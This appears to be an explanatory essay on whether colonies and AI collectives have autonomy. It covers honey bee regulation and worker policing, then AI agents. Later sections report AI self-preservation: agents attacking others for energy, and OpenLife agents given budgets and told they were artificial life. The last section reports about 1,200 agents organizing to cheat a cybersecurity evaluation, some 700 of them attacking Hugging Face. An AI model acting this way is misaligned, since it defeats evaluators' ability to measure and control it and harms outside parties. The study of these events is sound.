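
Canciani and colleagues consider the queen's pheromone decoupled because the queen is a constant presence, but a regulator has to respond differently to different conditions. A steady signal might slow every worker's development without helping the colony adjust the ratio of nurses to foragers. Queen pheromone can act as a regulator when the queen leaves or dies, but for much of the season it seems closer to a fixed constraint.

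The tryptophan repressor in bacteria is a standard example of regulation, yet it is part of a negative feedback loop, just as ethyl oleate is. This suggests how strict the test should be. If such a loop is acceptable, ethyl oleate and the *Pheidole* soldier pheromone should count as regulators too. If dependence on numbers rules them out, the status of the brood signals is also doubtful. In either case, the line between first-order and second-order signals is hard to defend.

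In termites, a signal's effect on caste development depends on which caste it comes from. Soldiers usually suppress the development of new soldiers, while the king and queen stimulate it. *Social interactions affecting caste development through physiological actions in termites* generalizes that members of the same caste tend to inhibit a caste's development and members of other castes tend to induce it. Whether the signal is decoupled is a separate question, and honey bees don't follow the termite rule, since both queen pheromone and brood ester slow the workers down.

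### Regulation or a richer kind of self-organization?

The data don't show whether the colony has a regulator or is self-organized in a more complicated way. Experiments show that queen and brood signals change how workers develop, but this is consistent with both views. Researchers who favor self-organization can add the signals to a model as further local interactions, much as Ulrich and colleagues added differences between larvae. Those who favor regulation can describe the same interactions as the work of a regulatory subsystem made up of the queen and brood.

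An experiment on swarms could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give groups of older workers the same number of larvae to feed and vary only the queen and brood pheromones. If the workers turned back into nurses equally often with and without the pheromones, that would count strongly against the explanation by Canciani and colleagues. If the pheromones made a large difference, a model based only on unmet demand would be inadequate. Even then, people could disagree about whether to call the result regulation.

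The five conditions for second-order autonomy don't require a yes-or-no answer. Worker bees maintain their own bodies, although they depend on the colony to survive. The colony produces comb, food and signals that no bee could sustain alone. These change what the workers do, often in response to circumstances, and help to keep the colony going. Decoupling is the colony's weakest point, but it comes in degrees, and the colony has some. On balance, the colony meets the conditions better than *Nostoc* does, but less clearly than an animal does.

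### Quick decisions and responses to stress

Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), also writing in the autonomy tradition, are more sceptical. In *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, they ask whether a colony can have a personality of its own, beyond the personalities of its members. They argue that consistent differences in behaviour between colonies, which researchers often treat as sufficient, are not enough, because by that standard the Homeostat, a simple electronic device built by Ross Ashby, would have a personality too. They require the colony's decisions to show closure of constraints, decoupling from the interactions of individuals, and regulation. They find closure in honey bee decisions, but not decoupling or regulation.

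When a swarm chooses a new nest site, for example, scouts dance to advertise the sites they have found, and the dances recruit more scouts. Dancers for poorer sites gradually give up, and scouts direct stop signals at bees dancing for rival sites. Eventually all the dancers favour one site, and the swarm takes off. Japyassú and colleagues think that a single group of recruits is only one constraint, comparable to a candle flame, but that stop signals between groups make closure possible.

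This seems too generous, because closure means that constraints help to maintain each other, whereas rival groups of dancers suppress each other until only one is left. Their example of nectar collection fits better. Foragers returning with nectar perform a "tremble dance" that recruits other bees to process it, and the foragers need those bees to take their loads. The judgement is evidently hard to make, since Japyassú and colleagues list Pharaoh's ants as having closure when they choose between trails, but later describe the same ants' trails as barely interacting.

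Japyassú and colleagues have a stronger case against decoupling. In an animal, nerve signals travel much faster than metabolism changes, so the nervous system can coordinate distant parts of the body. In a colony, the contacts between bees are both the processes that need coordinating and the means of coordinating them. Pheromone trails and piles of food are more independent of these contacts, but they change too slowly to direct a quick response. Japyassú and colleagues also find no third structure that corrects the interaction between two others when it goes wrong.

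This is compatible with much of what Canciani and colleagues say, because the signals they describe work over days and affect what workers develop into, so slowness is not a great handicap. A honey bee colony may regulate its members' development while leaving quick decisions to self-organization.

A colony also responds as a whole to threats such as heat, disease and pesticides. Sgolastra (2025), in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, describes these responses as the outermost of several layers of protection. Cells repair their DNA, individual bees groom themselves, and the colony removes dead or dying members. Sgolastra hypothesizes that each level absorbs small disturbances from the level below, so a colony can lose many workers and recover as long as it can still reproduce. But small failures can add up until the colony collapses, and researchers don't yet understand well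 how damage spreads from one level to the next.

Recovery of this kind shows that the colony maintains itself, but it isn't always evidence of regulation. Fanning can return an overheated nest to its normal temperature with each bee responding only to its own temperature threshold. Honey bees also sometimes raise the temperature of the nest to fight heat-sensitive pathogens, a response called social fever, so infection must change how they respond to temperature. That change could come from a signal that spreads through the colony, or from each bee reacting separately to signs of disease. Only a spreading signal would be good evidence of a colony-level regulator.

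## Egg-laying workers and the policing of insect colonies

A colony that regulates its workers' jobs well can still have a conflict over who reproduces. Honey bee workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and can lay unfertilized eggs. In bees, ants and wasps, fertilized eggs normally develop into females and unfertilized ones into males, so a worker can produce sons without mating. Colony members differ genetically, and a worker's own son carries more of her genes than a son of the queen does. An animal's cells mostly lack this conflict because their genes are nearly identical.

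### Whose sons carry a worker's genes?

Relatedness here means the share of a worker's genes that she can expect another individual to carry through recent common descent. She gets half of her genes from the queen and half from her father. Males have only one set of genes, so a father passes the same set to all his daughters. This gives four values:

- **Her own son, 1/2.** He carries half of her genes.
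- **The queen's son, 1/4.** He has no father, so he can share only the half of her genes that came from the queen, and each of those has an even chance of being in him.
- **A full sister's son, 3/8.** Full sisters share all of their father's genes and on average half of the queen's contribution, which makes them related by 3/4. The sister passes half of her genes to her son.
- **A half-sister's son, 1/8.** Half-sisters share genes only through the queen, so they are related by 1/4, and again half of that reaches the son.

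Suppose the queen mated with *n* males who fathered equal numbers of workers. Any other worker is then a full sister with probability 1/n, and the average relatedness to other workers' sons is

(1/n) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/n) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
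| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

If the queen mated once, a worker passes on more of her genes by letting her sisters' eggs live than by replacing them with the queen's. If the queen mated with more than two males, the worker does better by destroying other workers' eggs. She would still gain most from her own sons, so selection can favour both laying eggs and eating other workers' eggs. The queen gains from policing in either case, because she is twice as closely related to her sons as to her grandsons.

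Honey bee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so honey bees are a good species in which to look for worker policing. The biologist Francis Ratnieks published a mathematical version of this argument in 1988, a year before experiments showed that honey bee workers do destroy each other's eggs.

### What happens to the eggs

Ratnieks and Visscher put eggs laid by workers and by queens into honey bee colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

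Policing is probably less wasteful than the loss of more than half the queen-laid eggs suggests, because handling likely caused much of that loss. The experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that when researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, over two days workers wrongly removed only 9.6% of those in the cells for males. The queen soon refilled most of the emptied cells.

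Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay in ordinary hives. He chose four colonies in which most workers had a form of an enzyme that the queen lacked. A newly laid egg contains its mother's form of the enzyme, so an egg with the form the queen lacked could not be hers. Eight of the 413 male eggs collected within two hours of laying could not have been the queen's, compared with only four of the 1,549 collected after a night in the hive.

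Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%, after correcting for worker-laid eggs that had the same enzyme as the queen's and for those that workers had already eaten. In a separate test, workers removed half of the worker-laid eggs in under 30 minutes. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son. Although only about one worker in 10,000 lays eggs, Visscher concluded that continuing conflict maintains the colony's reproductive cooperation.

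### Does policing deter workers from laying?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honey bee with nine species of wasp. They measured the effectiveness of policing as 1 − w/q, where *w* is the share of worker-laid eggs that survive and *q* the share of queen-laid eggs. For the 1989 honey bee experiment this is 1 − 0.0067/0.4524, or 98.5%. They also dissected workers, or used earlier dissections, to find how many had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the range:

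| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

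Fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing, and the correlation was very strong (−0.94). In colonies with a queen, the most closely related workers laid the most, which is the opposite of what should happen if close kinship were the main reason that workers refrain from laying. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers laid less. Kinship does seem to restrain workers, but policing hides its effect in normal colonies.

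Ratnieks and Wenseleers later explained why kinship has only a limited effect. With *e* workers laying and *w* working, it pays another worker to start laying if

(r_son − r_male) / e > (r_sister + r_male) / w

The left side is her gain from replacing average males with her own sons, and the right side is her loss because the colony has one fewer helper and raises fewer young. These relatedness values also take account of how much each sex contributes to later generations. In a large colony without policing, where workers produce nearly all the males, r_son becomes 1, and r_male and r_sister both equal *r*, the relatedness among workers. The share of workers that lay then settles at

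(1 − r) / (1 + r)

Based on kinship alone, the expected share of workers that lay eggs is 14% if the queen mated once (r = 0.75), 33% if she mated twice (r = 0.5) and 54% for a honey bee colony (r = 0.3). Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008) point out in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that kinship alone would therefore leave most workers helping in many species, but can't explain a colony in which fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays. Policing can explain it, because laying an egg that other workers will almost certainly eat is not worth the lost labour. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call this restraint acquiescence.

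Acquiescence is mostly a product of evolution. Worker bees attack the egg rather than the bee that laid it, so she need not learn anything from losing it. Over many generations, selection favours workers that rarely try to lay. Some ants police more directly by attacking a laying worker until her ovaries shrink.

The rise in laying within a species after the queen is removed doesn't isolate the effect of policing, because her pheromones disappear along with the policing. Three of the ten species, including the Saxon wasp, showed no clear rise. The Norwegian wasp is the oddest case, because policing is 94% effective but about 8% of workers lay whether or not the colony has a queen. The overall pattern is strong evidence that policing deters workers from laying, but ten species are too few to show why it deters some wasps so much less than others.

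### Three explanations for why workers eat eggs

The relatedness argument predicts that workers police when the queen has mated with several males. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this with genetic data on 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produce. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced fewer than 10% of the males.

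Hammond and Keller think the harm that egg-laying workers do to the colony is an important part of why workers police each other. Workers that lay eggs and fight over reproduction spend less time finding food and caring for larvae, and together they may lay more eggs than the colony can raise. Stopping them could benefit the colony even when the queen mated only once. The European hornet fits this explanation because its queens usually mate once and its workers still police each other very effectively.

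Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a larger survey, of 90 species, that did find an effect of relatedness. Workers produced an average of 0.14% of the males where they were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Relatedness therefore seems to matter, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The two explanations are compatible, since policing can both save labour and favour closer relatives.

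The third explanation is hygiene. In 2004, Pirk and colleagues reported that worker-laid eggs hatch less often than queen-laid eggs, and suggested that honey bees remove them because they are less viable. Of four studies that compared hatching rates, two found lower rates for worker-laid eggs, one found no difference and one found slightly lower rates for queen-laid eggs.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply that honey bees don't remove dead eggs if a queen laid them, so they are not simply clearing out eggs that won't hatch. They add that a colony that loses its queen usually raises a large batch of males from worker-laid eggs, which would be impossible if most of those eggs were defective. A small difference in viability could still have helped policing evolve, but it can't account for the removal of nearly every worker-laid egg.

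### Control over who becomes a queen

Larvae have a similar conflict with the colony. A female that becomes a queen can have offspring of her own, whereas a worker mostly raises her mother's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if honey bee larvae could choose, about 56% of females should become queens. The actual figure is around 0.01%, because adult workers control the larvae's food and the size of their cells. This control also lets the colony raise a new queen when it needs one.

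Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* lack this control. Their queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells with the same amount of food, so each larva can in effect determine its own caste. Between 5% and 20% of females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year. The predicted figure is 20% in colonies whose queen mated once. The surplus queens can neither work nor start colonies alone, and the workers kill them. This policing limits the damage, but the colony has already used food to raise the queens and lost them as workers.

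Even where workers control feeding, some larvae evade this control. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, a few females in worker-sized cells develop into dwarf queens. According to Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens a colony raises but only 22% of those that reproduce, partly because workers kill them more readily than they kill normal queens.

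### The Cape honey bee

The most destructive escape from policing began in South Africa with the Cape honey bee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, a subspecies from the country's southern coast. Unusually, its workers' unfertilized eggs can develop into females, as *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* describes. A Cape worker can therefore produce daughters that are almost clones of herself, and those daughters can do the same.

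In the subspecies' own region, workers rarely reproduce while their colony has a queen. But they can also enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, and lay eggs there. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* describes what follows:

1. The Cape workers lay eggs even while the host queen is present, and the colony eventually loses her.
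2. Their daughters also lay eggs and do not forage.
3. With fewer and fewer foragers, the colony shrinks and dies.
4. The surviving parasites spread to other nests.

The host workers fail to stop this largely because they mistake the Cape workers for queens. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that Cape workers imitate several of the queen's secretions, including substances that help to mark her eggs. A rare strain of "anarchistic" honey bees uses some of the same chemicals, presumably to protect its eggs in its own colonies.

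All the parasitic workers in the range of *A. m. scutellata* descend from a single worker, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*. Since 1990 they have destroyed thousands of colonies a year, and the lineage has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. Like the transmissible dog tumour, it spreads from one group to another and lives on the work of members that still cooperate. The Cape lineage also shows that policing works only as well as the cues it relies on. The host colonies policed their own workers effectively, but the parasites smell like queens, which the hosts' own workers normally do not.

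### A divided organism

Strassmann and Queller call insect colonies "divided organisms" because their members are physically separate and genetically different. They still think colonies closely resemble organisms, because most of what workers do serves the colony. The foragers' tremble dance, for example, is useful only as part of a larger system.

The remaining conflicts can make a colony work badly. A mature colony of leafcutter ants (*Atta*) has millions of workers but only one queen, and when she dies, the colony dies too. Spare queens would prevent this, but Strassmann and Queller suggest that colonies lack them because rival queens might fight. When a honey bee colony raises several new queens, the first to emerge kills the others in their cells.

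Conflict can also look like cooperation. In many stingless bees, workers crowd around an empty cell, fill it with food in front of the queen and close it after she lays. Far more workers attend than the job requires, and the queen is often aggressive towards them. Strassmann and Queller suspect that much of the ritual is a contest over who lays the egg. Workers produce most of the males in some species and none in others.

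Strassmann and Queller don't think that internal conflict disqualifies a colony from being an organism, because ordinary organisms have some too. Many genomes contain stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. They count something as an organism only if it has very little actual conflict, and a honey bee colony can meet that standard even though its workers' genetic interests differ. None of the five conditions for second-order autonomy is about conflict, but a colony whose workers all stopped working to lay eggs would soon fail to maintain itself.

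### When workers can no longer leave

Policing probably didn't give rise to insect colonies. Boomsma and Gawne argue that colonies with permanent castes evolved only from families in which one mother had mated for life with one father. In ants, bees and wasps, a female in such a family is related to her sisters by 3/4 and to her brothers by 1/4. If she helps raise equal numbers of each, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Helping can then evolve if it lets her raise even slightly more young than she could alone.

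Once a lineage has evolved workers that can never mate, the change appears to be permanent. Boomsma and Gawne identify this step in ants, the higher termites, the group of bees that includes honey bees, and the group of wasps that includes hornets, and they know of no lineage that has since returned to solitary life. Some lineages have lost their workers, usually by becoming parasites of other colonies. The Cape lineage fits this pattern, since its workers have regained the ability to produce females but still can't live without a colony to exploit.

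Boomsma and Gawne compare lifelong monogamy to an animal's start from a single cell. Each makes members as closely related as their way of reproducing allows, and each seems necessary but not sufficient for the transition. They conclude that mechanisms for reducing conflict were unnecessary at first and became important only as colonies grew more elaborate. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also find little evidence that coercion started insect societies, although it now plays a large role in many of them.

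This order of events explains how a honey bee colony can hold together with a relatedness of only 0.3. If its distant ancestors were monogamous, queens began to mate with many males only after workers had lost the option of breeding alone. Low relatedness then made policing more worthwhile, and workers could not leave. But losing the ability to mate did not remove the conflict over sons, because a worker that must live in a colony can still gain by cheating inside it.

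### Is policing needed when interests coincide?

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement Is Central to the Evolution of Cooperation*, argue that cooperation at every level of life often depends on enforcement. Their examples include policing in societies, cells' mechanisms for silencing self-copying DNA, and inheritance from only one parent, as with mitochondria, which keeps two competing lineages from meeting in the same cell. They stress that enforcement is often hard to detect. It is hard to detect in a honey bee colony because most workers never lay an egg, and most of the eggs that workers do lay disappear within an hour.

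Sacha Engelhardt and Michael Taborsky agreed that enforcement is central but objected that this definition was too broad and did not separate manipulation by helping from manipulation by harming. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) replied that they found no merit in either objection. The breadth does matter for second-order autonomy, because the definition covers both preventing conflict and responding to it, and only responding looks like regulation. Inheriting mitochondria from one parent prevents a conflict from arising, whereas workers that eat eggs respond to something another member has done.

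Even the eating of eggs is an imperfect case of regulation. It depends on conditions, since workers spare the queen's eggs and stop policing some time after she is gone, and it helps maintain the colony by preserving its labour force. But it mainly controls which eggs survive, while other workers never lay because of evolution and their response to the queen and brood. And ordinary workers do the policing, with no special organ or caste for it, so this control is less separate from what it regulates than an animal's immune system is.

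In a group with identical interests, such as a perfect clone, r is 1 and the formula for laying workers predicts that the share reproducing selfishly will be (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), or zero. Such a group needs no policing to prevent this. Even among full sisters, the formula predicts that 86% of workers would help without policing, so partly shared interests are often enough for a working society.

Even in a clone, members can change, as mutated cells do in a body, and then their interests no longer coincide. They can also harm the group by mistake, for example by producing more young than it can feed. Correcting such mistakes would be useful even if no member gained from them at another's expense. Shared interests therefore reduce the need for policing, but the group still needs regulation. When a group already looks harmonious, the best evidence of how much policing contributes is what happens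 when it stops. In a honey bee colony that has lost its queen, more than a third of the workers start to lay eggs.

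## AI agents as parts: do they maintain themselves?

The first of the five conditions for second-order autonomy is that each member maintains itself, as a cell or a bee does. An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task, and an AI collective is a set of interacting agents. If the agents don't maintain themselves, the collective fails this condition, however well it regulates them.

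### What a cell rebuilds and an agent doesn't

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. It does this using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The weights are a constraint in much the same sense as an enzyme, because they shape which output follows from an input and running the model doesn't change them.

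A cell makes its own enzymes and replaces them as they wear out, whereas an AI agent normally makes neither its weights nor the chips it runs on. A company trains the model, technicians replace failed chips, and a user supplies the task. At ordinary temperatures, a cell that stops repairing itself soon falls apart, but an idle model's weights stay intact in storage, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start it again.

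Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar comparison in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), using three conditions for being an agent in the full sense:

| Condition | A bacterium swimming towards sugar | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it sustains itself and sets itself apart from its surroundings | Makes its own components and membrane | People build and maintain it |
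| Normativity: its own needs decide what is good or bad for it | Sugar keeps it going, and poisons break it down | Its training target comes from outside, and failure doesn't endanger it |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does | Swims towards the sugar and absorbs it | Responds to prompts, but partly steers itself by rereading its own output |

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools bring a model closer to meeting the last condition, but think these additions do nothing for the other two.

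The claim that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it is outdated, since developers now train models to check their own work. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a more durable point, that a model needs an outside signal to tell whether its output succeeded. An agent gets such a signal when it runs a program it has just written, but the standard it applies, that the program should work, comes from the task and not from anything the agent needs to keep existing. Philosophers who tie agency to self-maintenance haven't changed their verdict as models have become more capable, and *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) repeats it.

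### OpenLife: agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give agents a need of their own. They gave six agents access to the internet, messaging and payments, assigned them no task, and followed them for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. Each agent ran at intervals. Because the underlying models keep no memory between sessions, the agent began each one by reading text files that described who it was and how to act. It then did something and added to a stored memory, which it could later use to revise the files. Every use of the model drew on the agent's budget, and an agent would stop if its budget ran out, which the researchers treated as death. To keep running, an agent had to save money or earn some.

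At first one agent woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget waking at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a message to "the next self who wakes up". Later, the agents could set their own waking intervals.

Earning money was much harder. No agent earned enough to keep going before a starting balance of $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, the first income any agent had earned outside an assigned task. Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on an internet built for humans, with phone checks and tests meant to keep programs out. They also found that a model that handles assigned problems well is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going.

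The researchers measured two other changes:

- **Spontaneous activity.** They counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes. Such messages grew from a small share to the majority. But in late April the researchers had deleted an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and had begun telling the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged by itself.
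- **Differences between agents.** A statistical comparison of what the agents wrote when nobody had messaged them found almost no separation in early April and a clear one by mid-May. In conversation, the agents stayed hard to tell apart. The measure reflects what they wrote about, so it shows that their interests diverged, which is a long way from showing that each agent sustained itself.

The agents also warned each other about a fraudulent job site and signed records of one another's memories to certify that each was still the same agent. They devised a procedure for the group to confirm that an agent's host machine had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. These may be examples of constraints that a group produces, but they don't produce the models and machines that the agents run on. People still created accounts, repaired failures and changed the code, often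 at the agents' request. Masumori and colleagues claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis", which is a fair reading of their results.

### What the scarcity experiment shows

The project builds on an earlier simulation from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), which placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. At each step, an agent used one unit of energy if it stayed put or two if it moved, and it died if it ran out. Masumori and Ikegami never told the agents to survive, but did tell them that they could die and that killing another agent would yield its energy.

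In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and agents running on two Gemini models attacked in 50%. Agents running on the other five models never attacked. Those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku shared their energy in 83% of trials.

Another test set survival against a task. The agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure, and in one version they had to cross a poison zone that, according to the instructions, would soon kill them. GPT-4o went for the treasure every time when the path was safe but in a third of trials when poison was in the way, and two other models showed the same drop. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for the treasure every time in both versions.

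The published figures are consistent with only six trials per condition, so 83% means five out of six. Adding one sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five to one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. They think models absorb survival reasoning from human writing, and they leave open whether the result is a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching. But the drop could equally mean that the model was continuing the kind of story the instructions implied. Turning back from the poison is also ambiguous, because an agent might do so to survive or because it expects to die before it can finish the task.

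The experiment shows that some models, in some settings, act to protect the character they are playing, even when that means disobeying an instruction. It can't show that they maintain themselves, because the energy is a number in a simulation and nothing happens to the model when it reaches zero. Even a sincere wish to survive would not be first-order autonomy, which depends on what a system produces. A bacterium has first-order autonomy, presumably without wishing for anything. OpenLife's budget comes closer to a real need, because an agent with neither money nor an allowance stops running.

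### Does having a designer rule out autonomy?

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, argue that if a designer fully specifies a system's identity and the system can't regenerate its own make-up, it can only follow its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, therefore distinguish behavioural autonomy, acting without constant outside control, from constitutive autonomy, producing one's own identity. They object that in most evolutionary robotics experiments the experimenter decides in advance what counts as one agent.

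The same objection applies to OpenLife. The researchers chose to have six agents and gave each one its own files and accounts, although the agent sami chose its own name and the agents could rewrite their self-descriptions.

But a designed system could still be autonomous. If chemists built a bacterium from scratch and it then replaced its own membrane and enzymes, it would be as autonomous as any other bacterium. Di Paolo and Iizuka can accept this, since they think engineers could create the conditions for an identity to form itself. Their argument requires that the system regenerate itself, whoever built it.

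### Does it help to treat autonomy as a matter of degree?

*The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) argues that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a system has more of it when it controls a wider range of interactions with its surroundings through more layers of regulation. On this view, a system that only reacts and can't select among actions has no autonomy. A candle flame, for example, has none, even though it can recover from a puff of air.

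This doesn't guarantee AI agents a place on the scale, and Moreno and colleagues themselves doubt that a strictly designed system could be autonomous. A capable agent can take a very wide range of actions but produces almost none of what it needs to run. If we combined the two into one score, the agent's skill would obscure how much it depends on outside support.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) avoid this by scoring each constraint separately. For a system with *n* candidate constraints, they would report a profile (e₁, …, eₙ). Each e ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the evidence that the constraint matters, that the system regenerates it, and that nobody outside the system keeps supplying it.

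### Closure in any material

On this approach an artificial system could be autonomous if its dependencies closed on themselves, whatever it was made of. To test for closure, López-Díaz and Gershenson would map what each constraint depends on, disrupt the constraints, and see whether the system restores them. They would then repeat the analysis with different boundaries and time scales. They haven't applied this to OpenLife, but a rough version might look like this:

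| Constraint on an agent's behaviour | Who produces it | Would the agent restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | AI companies | No |
| Chips and hosting | Companies and the researchers | No |
| Programs that manage memory and waking | Mostly the researchers | In part at best |
| Self-description and policy files | Largely the agent | Probably, from its memory |

An agent's files are the best candidate for closure. They shape what the agent does in a session, which in turn shapes the next version of the files. Researchers could test this by deleting an agent's self-description and seeing whether it writes an equivalent one. But files don't wear out as enzymes do, so an agent has much less to maintain than a cell.

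A plant makes the enzymes and membranes that do its chemical work, but an AI agent is supplied with the model that does nearly all of its work. This difference weakens the argument that the weights belong to the agent's environment, like the hillside that directs water to a plant. If we count the model as environment, the system that remains is a set of files and memories that can do nothing alone.

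This also suggests that OpenLife's emphasis on income is slightly misplaced, because money is more like food than like a membrane. A *Hydra* that people feed by hand still rebuilds its own tissues, so an allowance alone wouldn't rule out autonomy. An agent that earned its whole budget would be more self-sufficient than sami, but income alone wouldn't give it closure, because it would still be buying the use of a model that others made and maintained.

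Some autonomy theorists think the material matters. Froese and Di Paolo describe an argument by Moreno and others that full autonomy requires complex chemistry, because molecules are active by themselves while the building blocks of a computer simulation are inert. This may be right about which materials can achieve closure, but it isn't a reason to deny that an artificial system has closure if tests show that it does.

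### Three verdicts on a collective

A group of agents might lack second-order autonomy because its members lack first-order autonomy. This is the natural conclusion about an ordinary AI collective whose models, computing power and tasks all come from people.

The group could in principle maintain itself even though its parts don't. It would then resemble a cell more than an animal, because a cell maintains itself using parts, such as enzymes, that can't maintain themselves. Strictly speaking, the group would have first-order autonomy.

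Froese and Di Paolo's simulation gives a faint idea of how this could begin. Two simple components moved along a line and could detect each other only when they overlapped. After an automated search had tuned their controllers, they moved back and forth across each other while travelling together in one direction. When the researchers replaced one component with a recording of its earlier movements, the pattern did not form, so it depended on both components responding to each other. Froese and Di Paolo still judged that the pair fell short of constitutive autonomy, partly because it had nothing else to interact with. An AI collective would need to do far more, including maintaining its models and machines.

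The remaining view is that a collective has second-order autonomy to a degree, because its members maintain some of what they depend on. Biology gives this view some support, since parts often lose independence as the whole gains it. Moreno and colleagues note that cells in a body keep their metabolic autonomy while the body restricts how they interact. Worker bees, too, can no longer live and breed alone. Members therefore can't be required to be independent in order to count as autonomous.

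A worker bee can't survive alone, but she still maintains her own body. An AI agent may act quite independently while maintaining very little of itself. The bee's example is a good reason not to require that agents be able to survive alone, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement that they maintain themselves.

The first verdict seems correct for most current agents. The OpenLife agents have a slightly better claim to partial autonomy, because they rewrite some of the files that govern their behaviour. Neither verdict settles whether a collective regulates its members, because an agent can act against what its group needs, or change course when the group responds, without maintaining itself.

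## The July 2026 message board: how 1,200 AI agents organized themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found a place to leave each other messages. In under a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed coordinators, recruiters and rules for sharing resources. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in the process. Nobody designed this organization, so it is a useful case for asking whether a group of agents can start to regulate its own members.

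The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself as it works through a problem. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

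### From a request for help to a division of labour

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of the agents had the same problem, because a large share of the evaluation's tasks were impossible by mistake. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, so they may already have been ready to cooperate.

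*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step of this cooperation with groups of 70 agents running on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One line in their settings mentioning a shared board was enough for agents to begin coordinating on it.

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. Over the whole period, METR counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 that dealt with coordination, such as plans and assignments. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams. Three roles developed on the larger projects:

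- **Coordinators** divided up the work and assigned it to other agents, who often passed parts of it on.
- **Owners** took charge of a line of research or a shared file.
- **Recruiters** looked for agents willing to take part in risky experiments.

Agents also passed work to one another. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget for running. The founder sent it a dossier of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer became a leading coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

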